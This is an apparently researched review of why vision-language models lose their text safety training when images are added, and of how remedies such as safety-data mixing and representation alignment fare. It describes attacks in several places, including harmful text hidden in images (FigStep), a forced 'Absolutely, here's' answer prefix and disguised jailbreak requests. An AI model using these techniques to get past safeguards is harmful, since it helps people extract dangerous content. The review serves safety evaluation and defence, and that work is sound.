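# What the success of multimodal safety remedies reveals about the cause of safety loss

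## What are the rival explanations, and what does each predict about a remedy?

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and replies in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing component to a finished large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. The language model has normally already had safety training, in which its developers train it on examples and ratings of good behaviour until it refuses, for instance, to explain how to forge a document. After the conversion, the model often answers requests it used to refuse, especially when they come with an image.

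Researchers disagree about why models become less safe when they are extended to handle images. On one view, learning to handle images overwrites the safety behaviour that the model learned in text. On another, that behaviour survives, but images reach the model in a form that does not trigger it. There are two main kinds of remedy. Data mixing adds safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, to the multimodal training data. Representation alignment makes the model's internal response to an image resemble its response to equivalent text. Both can sharply reduce harmful answers, but how much a remedy's success reveals about the cause depends on how developers assemble and train these models.

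### Anatomy and training of a vision-language model

A clear example is LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from three parts. The first is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a grid of number vectors describing its regions. The last is the backbone, an existing chat model called Vicuna. Between them sits the connector, which in LLaVA is a single matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output for a picture, the backbone receives

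H = W · Z,

where each vector in H has the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the backbone. The backbone can therefore process a picture as if it were a run of extra words at the start of the prompt. Nothing in the arithmetic makes those vectors coincide with the vector of any actual word, though.

LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the backbone stay frozen while the connector W is trained on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the backbone can produce the caption from the converted picture. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains both the connector and the backbone on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. GPT-4 wrote these from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the pictures. The model is trained to predict only the assistant's side of each exchange, which is nearly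 always a helpful answer.

The backbone receives its safety training before both stages. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that neither stage normally contains safety data for image inputs, at least in openly published models, so any caution the finished model has must come from the backbone. Only the second stage can damage the backbone's safety behaviour, because the first leaves the backbone's weights unchanged.

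Newer models still use the three-part design, but their training has more stages. Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's models, describes a connector-only stage for Qwen3-VL, followed by three stages that update every weight, on about 2.1 trillion tokens in total. The later stages include text-only data, which also makes up a third of the supervised examples. One later step trains the backbone on text alone, and the last uses reinforcement learning on both text and image tasks. Any of these might prevent or repair damage that LLaVA's simpler recipe does not address. Much of the research on remedies uses LLaVA, so its results may not carry over to models trained like Qwen3-VL.

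### Three accounts of the loss

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of the forgetting account in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. In this account, visual instruction tuning changes the weights that produced the backbone's refusals, and because almost nothing in the tuning data rewards refusing, training does nothing to preserve those weights. Earlier work on text-only models had already found that further training on even a small amount of text could weaken a model's safety.

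If forgetting causes the safety loss, the damage should appear even without an image. Zong and colleagues tested this by sending identical text to the original backbone and to the language model inside the finished system. Forgetting would make the second refuse less often. Restoring safety on text should also restore it on images, but only if the undamaged backbone would have handled images safely. If it would not have, forgetting could still explain part of the safety loss, but not all of it.

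The unfamiliar-input account starts from the connector, which joins the model's vision and language parts. Each layer of the model represents an input as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that because the two parts were trained separately, inputs with images produce hidden states in a different region from inputs with text alone. The distance between these regions is called the modality gap. Safety training covered only the text region.

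A model can understand an unfamiliar input well enough to carry out a harmful request and yet fail to refuse it. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) points to an explanation from earlier work by Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to cover every domain where the model is capable. Connector training fits this description well, because it teaches the model to describe pictures but gives it no practice in refusing requests about them.

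Liu, Shang and colleagues put the hypothesis into a formula. Let h(x, img) be the hidden state for a text x with a picture, h(x) the state for the text alone, and h(x, blank) the state for the text with a meaningless picture. Then

h(x, img) = h\*(x, img) + α [h(x, blank) − h(x)].

h\* is the state the model would have if it took in the picture's content without being displaced by the picture's mere presence. The bracketed term is that displacement, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it acts. Subtracting α times the bracketed term from the observed state should recover h\*, and a program can do this while the model runs, without changing any weights. So the account predicts that the finished model stays safe on text alone, and that moving its image representations back toward text restores its refusals.

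The modality-gap explanation also suggests that models with a wider gap should be less safe. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that pattern across several open models. This correlation is weak evidence by itself because the models differ in other ways. The same paper found that the gap arises in pretraining, before instruction tuning, and persists afterwards. Because the gap exists before the backbone changes, it cannot be a side effect of forgetting.

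Wang and colleagues propose a third possibility, compliance bias. In the tuning data, nearly every request that accompanies an image gets a full answer, so the model may simply learn to answer any request that comes with an image. The fault is learned during tuning, as with forgetting. The model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but does not act on the difference when an image is present, which is also true in the unfamiliar-input account.

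If the model can still recognise harm, it needs practice in refusing, not lessons about harm. Wang and colleagues worked out what would happen if it could not. Suppose 2,000 of 7,000 training examples are refusals, about 29%, and all of them refuse harmless requests. A model that could not recognise harm could only copy that proportion. It would refuse at most 29% of harmful requests, so attacks would still succeed about 70% of the time. It would also refuse ordinary visual tasks, which would lower its scores on them by 15 to 20%. If it instead refused mainly harmful requests, that would mean it could still recognise harm.

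### Reasoning from cure to cause

In medicine, inferring the cause of an illness from the treatment that relieves it is called reasoning *ex juvantibus*. Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, criticised this reasoning in advertisements for antidepressants. The drugs raise serotonin and may relieve depression, but it does not follow that low serotonin caused the depression, any more than aspirin's effect on a headache shows that the brain was short of aspirin. The drugs may work in another way. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review by Moncrieff and colleagues, mentions two that researchers have proposed, an amplified placebo effect and a general blunting of emotion. Conversely, *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, a reply to that review, argues that a drug can be effective even if the theory about the cause is wrong.

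A model trained with safety data mixed in might recover what it forgot, but it might also learn a new, shallower rule. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found models that had learned to refuse partly based on a question's first word, because that word happened to go with refusals in the safety data. Such a model can do very well on a standard test even when the remedy has repaired none of the three suspected causes.

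Representation alignment has a similar problem. In many models, the hidden states of requests the model refuses differ from those of requests it answers along a particular direction, called the refusal direction. Pushing any hidden state along this direction should make refusal more likely, whatever weakened the model's safety. A correction meant to undo the effect of an image could accidentally include some of this push.

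A remedy therefore tells us most about the cause when it acts on one suspected cause and leaves the others alone. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) shows one way to arrange this. The method estimates a refusal direction r from harmful text requests, by comparing those the model refuses with those it wrongly answers. It then measures the displacement between text inputs and inputs in other media with the same meaning, and removes whatever part of that displacement lies along r. With r scaled to length 1, the step is

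g = g_raw − (g_raw · r) r.

The remaining drift direction g is at right angles to the refusal direction r, so subtracting g does not directly push the model to refuse at that layer. But if images cause harm partly by moving states along r, removing the component along r also discards some of the real effect, and a weak result would then be hard to interpret.

Training experiments can also isolate a cause. Zong and colleagues had found harmful examples in LLaVA's tuning data, which left it unclear whether the tuning itself or those examples reduced safety. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered unsafe text and images out of the data before training, so that any remaining safety loss would come from the adaptation itself.

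Controls matter just as much. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to every request and changed nothing else. On three of four commercial models, refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose by 23 to 51 percentage points. Refusals barely changed on the fourth or on three open models. The blank image also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. Anyone who tested the blank image as a safety remedy on those commercial models, and looked only at harmful requests, would have concluded that it works. The result is also awkward for all three accounts, because they try to explain why images make models less cautious, and the blank image made some models more cautious.

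Failed remedies can reveal more than successful ones about which account is right, provided researchers report the failures. All three accounts predict that safety examples with images will help, so the success of that remedy is hardly evidence for one over another. Results from the other remedies in the table distinguish the accounts better.

| Remedy | If the cause is forgetting | If the cause is unfamiliar input | If the cause is compliance bias |
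|---|---|---|---|
| Add text-only safety data | Refusals return for text and images | Images stay unsafe | Images stay mostly unsafe |
| Add safety data with images | Refusals return | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| Add refusals of harmless image requests | Refusals rise evenly, harmful or not | Depends on whether the model still registers the harm | Refusals rise mainly for harmful requests |
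| Move image representations toward text, weights unchanged | At best, image safety matches the weakened text safety | Image safety returns to the backbone's level on text | Refusals may return, if the habit depends on the input looking like an image |
| Keep the backbone frozen throughout | No loss | Loss remains | Little or no loss |

The fourth row is less decisive than it looks. If the model has learned to comply whenever it detects an image, making the image look like text removes that cue, and the correction succeeds for a reason that has little to do with unfamiliarity. The accounts are also compatible, since a model could lose some safety on text and much more when given an image.

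### Safety tests and their metrics

A remedy can pass one kind of safety test and fail another, depending on which part of the input is harmful. In the simplest case, the user types a harmful request and attaches an irrelevant picture. VLSafe, one of the test sets that Liu, Shang and colleagues used, has 1,110 such requests, all answerable without looking at the image. Researchers can keep the text the same while they remove the picture, blank it out or replace it with a caption, and see what difference that makes.

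In a typographic attack, the typed prompt is innocuous and the harmful text is inside the image. In FigStep, a widely used example, the user gives the model a picture of a list with a harmful title and empty items, and asks it to fill them in. The model has to read the text in the picture to recognize that the request is harmful.

The harm can also lie in what the picture depicts, with no harmful words anywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by pairing every image with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity shown. Some benchmarks mix the categories, such as MM-SafetyBench, which includes generated pictures of a harmful topic with the harmful phrase printed underneath.

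Li and colleagues compared the arrangements on ten recent models. When the user typed the harmful request outright, half of the models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture was. Under the neutral request, refusal rates ranged from 62 to 100% when the image contained harmful words, and from 10 to 93% when it only depicted something harmful. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89% and 58% of the time. Four of the ten models were released as natively multimodal, meaning that vision was not added to a finished text model, and they too refused harmful words in an image more often than harmful pictures. These results complicate any explanation based on loss. The backbone demonstrably handled typed requests correctly to begin with, but text training may never have taught it which pictures call for a refusal, in which case it had no such behaviour to lose.

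The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers compute it in different ways. Zong and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even a useless one. Lee and colleagues used a second model, trained to classify content, to label replies as harmful or not. Wang and colleagues tried both methods and got lower rates from the classifier, because it did not classify some of the sensitive topics as harmful. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

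A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a fair test also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The standard test, XSTest, includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Results should be compared with those of the original backbone, which may have been overcautious itself, because a remedy that restored its behaviour would also restore its excess caution. That baseline is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused 68% of XSTest's safe questions, while Zong and colleagues report that it answered 68% of them. Different prompts or lists of refusal phrases might explain the discrepancy, but neither paper establishes the cause.

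## How much safety is lost on text alone, and how much more with an image?

Researchers have measured how visual instruction tuning changes a backbone's answers to text, and how adding an image changes the finished model's answers. Very few have measured both on the same requests, so the size of each safety loss is better known than how the two combine.

### Losses on text alone

Zong and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and for MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model built on Llama 2 Chat. They used XSTest, which has both safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, and AdvBench, which has about 500 explicitly harmful instructions. The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered.

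| Backbone → finished model | Unsafe XSTest questions | Safe XSTest questions | AdvBench instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% | 3.3% → 6.5% |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% | 0.4% → 2.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% | 0.0% → 19.0% |

All three models became less safe on text, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the test. The larger LLaVA lost less than 2 points on AdvBench. But when Zong and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", it answered 74.2% of the AdvBench instructions, while its backbone answered 49.8%.

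The models also answered more of the safe questions. For the smaller LLaVA, the gap between the safe and unsafe answer rates was 64.5 points before tuning and 64.7 after. By this crude measure, it still distinguished the two sets as well as before, but had become more likely to answer questions of either kind. That would be a milder kind of forgetting than the name suggests. The evidence is mixed, though. Zong and colleagues' figures imply that Vicuna's refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 26.0% to 8.8%, while Lee and colleagues report that they hardly changed under the same recipe, from 27.3% to 25.3%.

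Zong and colleagues retrained the LLaVA models without the 247 tuning examples that a safety classifier had flagged as harmful, including explicit sexual content and jailbreak prompts, to see how much of the loss these examples had caused. The smaller model then answered 22.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions instead of 26.5%, which undoes about a quarter of the increase. The larger model went from 10.0% to 6.5%, which undoes most of its increase and is close to its backbone's 5.5%. With the "Absolutely" instruction, however, the larger model still answered 63.5%, well above its backbone. Harmful examples therefore explain some of the loss, but how much varies from test to test. The classifier probably missed some harmful examples, so harmless data may not have caused all of the remaining loss.

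The number of weights that training changes is a poor predictor of how much safety is lost. Zong and colleagues also tuned LLaVA with LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. After LoRA training on the original data, the smaller model answered 31.0% of unsafe XSTest questions, more than after full tuning. With the cleaned data, the two methods gave similar rates, 21.5% and 22.5%. Their explanation is that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones.

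Lee and colleagues used their filtered data to tune Llama 2 Chat with LLaVA-1.5's recipe. The attack success rate on text still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% as training went on. Those figures are averages over two tests. The rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, where many requests are disguised to get past a model's safety training. The average evidently gives most of its weight to WildJailbreak.

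In a second run, on Vicuna, the score rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. This may not independently confirm the filtered-data result, because Lee and colleagues list exactly the same scores for the publicly released LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training data nobody had filtered in this way.

Llama 2 Chat's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after tuning. General damage to the backbone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the safety loss, at least in this model.

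### Changes inside the backbone

Lee and colleagues then gave the tuned and untuned models the same harmful questions and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the last position in each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was close to 1 in the first layers and fell to about 0.2 in the deepest. In layers 6 to 14, which earlier research on text models had identified as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests, it was about 0.5.

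The similarity of 0.5 fits the forgetting account but does not establish it. Deeper layers diverged even more, so the divergence is not specific to the safety layers. Each layer also works on the output of the one before, so a low similarity at layer 10 could come from weights that changed at layer 3. There is no matching figure for harmless questions, whose hidden states might have diverged just as much. Hidden states can also change a lot in directions unrelated to refusal.

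A better test is to stop those layers from changing. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 during tuning, the attack success rate on text was 41.3%, against 58.6% with nothing frozen. (The 58.6% should match the 54.4% in their main results, and they do not explain the difference.) Freezing other layers instead did not lower the rate, even when nearly twice as many were frozen. It was 65.3% with the first six layers frozen and 61.6% with the upper seventeen frozen.

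This is causal evidence that changes to the middle layers produce part of the text loss, but not all of it, since 41.3% is still about four times the original backbone's rate. The rate on image tests fell less, from 97.3% to 91.5%.

### The same request as text and as an image

The clearest measurement of the image's own effect is in *MMALIGNER*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They took 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, which has each request as plain text and as a combination of text and image intended to ask for the same thing. They sent both versions to four open models and two commercial ones.

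| Model | Refused as text | Refused with image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral 7B) | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

Each row compares a model with itself, so any text safety lost through forgetting already lowers the first column. A general weakening of refusals therefore cannot by itself explain why the second column is lower, though compliance bias still could.

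Another possible explanation is that the image version was vaguer and the models failed to identify what the user wanted. In the first of two checks for this, Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each request, and both classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. But they were given only the text part of the image version, so their results cannot establish that the picture conveyed the harmful part of the request, or that the model under test could recognize it.

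The second check is more convincing because it is based on the models' actual replies. GPT-5.4-mini compared the replies that were not refusals with the original text request. Between 83% and 98% of them, depending on the model, addressed the request at least partly. For Llama-3.2-Vision, 80% addressed it fully and another 15% partly, so the model understood most of the requests it failed to refuse. For LLaVA-NeXT, only 25% addressed it fully and 69% partly. The partial category includes replies that are merely on topic, which a model could give without understanding what made the request harmful.

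The sizes of the drops are less certain than the table suggests. In a later experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues report refusal rates for the same unmodified open models on 772 of the same 972 image requests. LLaVA refused 25.4% of those, or about 196, although it refused only about 6 of the full set in the first experiment. The scoring or the set-up must have changed between the two. Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.5% in the later experiment, which would be a drop of 45 points from its original text rate. The drop would be 15 points for Llama-3.2-Vision, which refused 61.3%, and barely 1 point for LLaVA-NeXT, which refused 29.2%. There are no text rates from the second experiment, so these drops are only a guide to how much the scoring could matter.

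A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. In the later experiment, the safety classifier Llama Guard rated 86% of Qwen2.5-VL's replies and 90% of Llama-3.2-Vision's as harmless, far more than the share that were refusals.

These paired requests also make two changes at once, adding a picture and moving some of the harmful content out of the typed text. Liu, Shang and colleagues isolated the first change in one of their tests by adding a blank picture to an unchanged request. A blank picture can make a model more cautious or less. In the experiment by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, it made some commercial models more cautious, but it raised the attack success rate from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and did not change the rate significantly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The presence of a picture is therefore unlikely, by itself, to explain a drop of 32 points or more on Qwen2.5-VL, and moving the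 harmful content out of the text is a better candidate. This is an inference, because the two experiments used different requests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran experiments that push hidden states toward refusal, and concluded that the safety learned in text is intact but that image inputs bypass it. The paired refusal rates alone do not establish this.

### Why the two losses cannot simply be subtracted

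After tuning, Lee and colleagues' version of Llama 2 Chat had an attack success rate of 96.2% on image tests. Its rate on text tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Subtracting these figures may not separate the causes reliably, but if it did, the 44.0-point rise on text would reflect forgetting and the remaining 41.8 points would reflect the effect of images, about half each.

The sum fails because the text and image tests contain different requests. If SorryBench were the only text test, 19.7 points of the loss would be attributed to forgetting and 70.0 to images. With WildJailbreak alone, the figures would be 47.2 and 38.1. The model and the image score are the same in both cases, but forgetting's share of the total rises from 22% to 55%, so changing the text test is enough to reverse which cause appears larger.

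The image score is the average of the scores on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and SIUO. The original backbone has no image score because it cannot process images. It might have responded unsafely to some of the same requests in text form, particularly those from SIUO, where the picture and the question each look harmless but are unsafe together.

Matched requests would solve this part of the problem. Let A be the backbone's attack success rate on a set of text requests, B the finished model's rate on the same text, and C its rate on image versions of those requests. Then

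C − A = (B − A) + (C − B).

Zong and colleagues measured A and B. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured refusal rates corresponding to B and C, but for different requests. Even with all three, we would know only how much the rate rose at each step, not what caused it.

Suppose that a backbone with unchanged weights, connected to an image encoder, would answer 90% of harmful image requests. If tuning raises that to 96%, the changed weights add only 6 points to the image problem, however much damage they do on text. If the unchanged backbone would instead answer 15%, the changed weights account for 81 points. Both cases are compatible with 54.4% on text and 96.2% on images, and we can't tell them apart without the image score of a model whose backbone never changed, which is missing.

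### Models with a frozen backbone

Llama 3.2 Vision comes close to being a vision model with an unchanged language model. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), its engineers trained the image encoder and an adapter but left the language model's parameters alone, so that developers could replace the text-only Llama 3.1 with the new models without losing any text ability. The announcement then describes several rounds of further training on conversations and preferences, but doesn't say outright that the language model stayed frozen during those rounds.

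*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the vision experiments that preceded the release in more detail. Meta first attached the adapter to a frozen language model that had not yet had chat training, and trained the adapter on about 6 billion image-text pairs. It then swapped in the instruction-tuned language model, also frozen, and trained only the encoder and adapter on conversations about images. Meta also applied the later preference training to the vision adapters. It seems likely that Meta used the same procedure for Llama 3.2, given its promise about text ability. If so, vision training never changed the released model's backbone.

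In that case, changes to the backbone weights explain none of Llama-3.2-Vision's drop from 76.2% to 49.3% in the paired test. The drop is about as large as Qwen2.5-VL's, whose developers did train the backbone on images. The comparison is weak because the two models differ in so many other ways, but freezing the backbone did not protect Llama from a substantial loss.

Meta gave the adapter some safety training by adding what it calls "safety mitigation data" in the later stages, but it does not disclose how much or what kind. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, refers to the same safety measures as in Llama 3 and mentions mitigations for only one image-specific risk, that the model might identify people in pictures. Supervised and preference training together took 1,120 GPU hours, compared with 245,000 for the adapter's pretraining. Without the safety data, the drop might have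 been larger.

Freezing the backbone rules out forgetting here, but not compliance bias. Llama's adapter is far larger than LLaVA's single-matrix connector. It consists of new layers, inserted after every fourth layer of the backbone, that use information from the image to change the hidden states of the text. Such an adapter is large enough to learn a compliance bias itself, for instance by pushing those states toward answering whenever an image is present. The loss could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs, from a bias learned by the adapter, or from both.

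Evidence from other models with frozen backbones is weaker. InstructBLIP, an earlier vision-language model, keeps its Vicuna backbone frozen and trains only a module between the backbone and the image encoder. Zong and colleagues tested it and nine other models on harmful requests involving images, and all ten answered at high rates. However, the researchers had no matching text versions of the requests for comparison. They also identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, so a model that responded to a harmful question with a bland caption would have been counted as answering it.

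Meta also built a speech version of Llama 3 with the language model frozen. Its adapter is closer to LLaVA's connector, because it turns sound into inputs that the backbone reads alongside words. For part of the training, engineers gave the language model a transcript of each spoken prompt and used its reply as the target for the audio. In principle, this would carry refusals over from text to speech if the model refused some of those prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a safety test on recordings labelled for toxicity. The test checked the output for toxic language, not for refusals of harmful spoken requests, so it doesn't show whether the frozen backbone's refusals survived the change from text to sound.

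## What does mixing safety data into multimodal training repair?

Visual instruction tuning data contains almost no refusals, so the obvious remedy is to add some. In most experiments, this nearly eliminates harmful answers to requests with images. The effect on text-only requests is much less consistent, and it is more informative about the cause of safety loss than the success on images is.

### VLGuard and its two uses

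Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 2,000 images from collections of hateful and political memes, deceptive advertisements, objects such as weapons, and personal photographs. About half the images are harmful in themselves, and each of these comes with one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. Each safe image comes with two instructions, one harmless and one harmful. For a picture of a woman watching a musician, the harmless instruction is to interpret her expression, and the harmful one is to give personal details about the people shown. A version of GPT-4 that can read images wrote the instructions and the replies.

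VLGuard's training data contains about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, of which 2,000 are refusals and about 1,000 are helpful answers. The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, and its appendix swaps the two numbers, but these totals hold either way. Every pair includes an image, so if training on VLGuard makes a model safer on text alone, the improvement must have carried over from examples with images.

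In data mixing, Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to the usual tuning data, where it made up only 0.3% of the mix for LLaVA-1.5. In post-hoc safety tuning, they briefly trained the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from the original tuning data. This took less than an hour on two GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The table gives the percentage of prompts each version answered. The suffix is the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's".

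| Prompts | Vicuna backbone | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With data mixing | With post-hoc tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 3.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench, with suffix | 69.4 | 78.3 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 9.5 | 26.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| XSTest, safe | 74.0 | 91.2 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| FigStep | – | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard test, safe image with harmful instruction | – | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
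| VLGuard test, harmful image | – | 72.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The mixed model did not lose ability on ordinary tasks. Its average score on two image question-answering tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.6, and human raters had no overall preference between its replies to harmless requests and the original model's.

Mixing in safety data did more than preserve the backbone's refusals, since the mixed model was safer on text than its backbone, Vicuna. It answered 10.6% of the suffixed prompts, while Vicuna answered 69.4%. It also answered more of the safe XSTest questions than Vicuna did, so it was not just more cautious. The gap between its answer rates on safe and unsafe questions was 78.4 points, against 64.5 for Vicuna. The mixed model must have learned something about refusing that its backbone never had, so the size of the improvement doesn't measure how much safety visual tuning had removed.

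However, the mixed model's advantage over its backbone depends on how replies are scored. The figures above rely on refusal phrases, but Zong and colleagues also used Llama Guard to classify whether replies were harmful. On the suffixed prompts the results were similar, with 81.0% of Vicuna's replies and 11.9% of the mixed model's classified as harmful. On the unsafe XSTest questions, Llama Guard classified 1.5% of Vicuna's replies as harmful, 11.0% of LLaVA's and 8.0% of the mixed model's. By that measure, data mixing undid only about a third of the safety loss on those questions.

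Zong and colleagues tested whether the model had learned only the kinds of harm in the dataset by repeating the post-hoc tuning with 500 safety examples, none of them about privacy. The tuned model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test, so its refusals evidently extended beyond the topics in the tuning data. But this part of the test has no harmless images, so a model that refused all images would have scored equally well.

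The post-hoc recipe needs its 5,000 ordinary examples. When Zong and colleagues tuned on VLGuard alone, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Adding the ordinary examples raised it to 80.8%, and adding 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset worked equally well. Scores on ordinary image questions hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the over-refusal.

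### A repair that mostly misses text

Lee and colleagues used VLGuard in much the same ways but got very different results for text. They tuned Llama 2 Chat on their filtered version of LLaVA's data, either with VLGuard mixed in (they call this multitask learning) or followed by a separate stage on VLGuard alone (sequential learning). They repeated both runs on Vicuna. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of safe XSTest questions that each model refused.

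| Backbone and safety training | Text attacks | Image attacks | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat before visual tuning | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, no safety data | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Vicuna before visual tuning | 11.6 | – | 27.3 |
| Vicuna, no safety data | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 |
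| Vicuna, VLGuard mixed in | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 |
| Vicuna, VLGuard afterwards | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 |

With Llama 2 Chat, data mixing removed nearly all of the successful image attacks but less than a quarter of the rise in successful text attacks. It barely increased over-refusal or lowered scores on ordinary image tasks.

The rate for images averaged 3.1%, but that average evidently gives little weight to SIUO, where the rate was 39.5%. In SIUO, only the combination of picture and question is unsafe. The rate was 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and zero on FigStep. Even within images, data mixing therefore repaired the response to fairly obvious attacks much better than the response to subtle ones.

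Adding VLGuard afterwards made both kinds of attack fail almost completely, but it did not always return the model to its backbone's original behaviour. Vicuna originally refused 27.3% of the safe questions, and the model built on it refused 92.8% after the extra stage. The Llama 2 Chat result is consistent with a return to the original behaviour, because that backbone had also refused 68.0% of the safe questions. Lee and colleagues used no ordinary examples to balance the refusals, which probably explains why their models over-refused so much more than those trained with Zong and colleagues' post-hoc recipe.

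The extra stage also reduced Llama 2 Chat's average on three tests of image understanding from about 64% to 42%. Almost all of the drop came from one test, MME, which fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so a model that could not see the images would get about half right by guessing. A score of 2% suggests refusals, or replies in a form the scoring program did not accept, more than a lost ability to interpret pictures.

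### Why the two studies disagree about text

The choice of backbone does not explain the disagreement, because Zong and colleagues' smaller LLaVA uses Vicuna, and Lee and colleagues found only a small improvement on text with Vicuna too. The rest of the training mix probably doesn't explain it either. Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to the original tuning data, while Lee and colleagues first removed unsafe examples from theirs. If anything, Lee and colleagues' cleaner data should have made text safety easier to keep.

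A more likely explanation is the choice of text tests. AdvBench's harmful requests are plainly worded, even with the "Absolutely" suffix, while many of WildJailbreak's are disguised. In Lee and colleagues' Llama run, data mixing lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.1% to 48.6%, undoing a fifth of the rise caused by visual tuning. On SorryBench, the rate fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, undoing about half of the rise. Lee and colleagues also scored replies with a later version of Llama Guard, and Zong and colleagues had already found a less favorable result on XSTest with the earlier version. So the two studies may well be compatible, with data mixing restoring refusals of plainly worded text requests but doing much less for disguised ones. This is a conjecture, because neither study ran the other's text tests.

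In the Llama run, most image attacks stopped working, but the text attack success rate remained 34 points above the backbone's. If data mixing worked only by preventing forgetting, text and image safety should have recovered together. Most of the text safety did not return, so the new image refusals can't have depended on its recovery. The model probably learned to refuse requests with images more or less separately. Both the unfamiliar-input account and compliance bias allow for this, because VLGuard gives the model practice refusing when an image is present.

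The image tests may have been easier to pass, which would exaggerate the gap between image and text recovery. FigStep's attacks all follow one pattern, and the repair was also incomplete on SIUO, which is less formulaic. But text safety did not fully recover even on SorryBench, where the rate stayed at 15.8%, compared with 6.5% for the backbone. Data mixing did not repair much of the text loss, and a developer who ran only the image tests would have concluded that the model was repaired.

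### Preference training on SPA-VL

Safety examples can also be comparisons. The SPA-VL dataset gives each image and question a preferred answer and a worse one, and training on it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Lee and colleagues trained a model on SPA-VL after visual tuning. The model was built on Tulu 2, which has the same architecture as Llama 2. They avoided Llama 2 Chat because it had already had preference training, which would have made the effect of SPA-VL hard to isolate.

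The attack success rate fell from 95.4% to 14.0% on image tests and from 64.7% to 19.5% on text tests. So training on examples with images can make a model much safer on text, even though data mixing had barely done so. The same training lowered the Vicuna-based model's text rate from 58.7% to 33.9%, recovering about half of the loss. The training also made both models refuse more safe XSTest questions, with refusals rising from 14.4% to 42.0% for Tulu 2 and from 25.3% to 57.0% for Vicuna.

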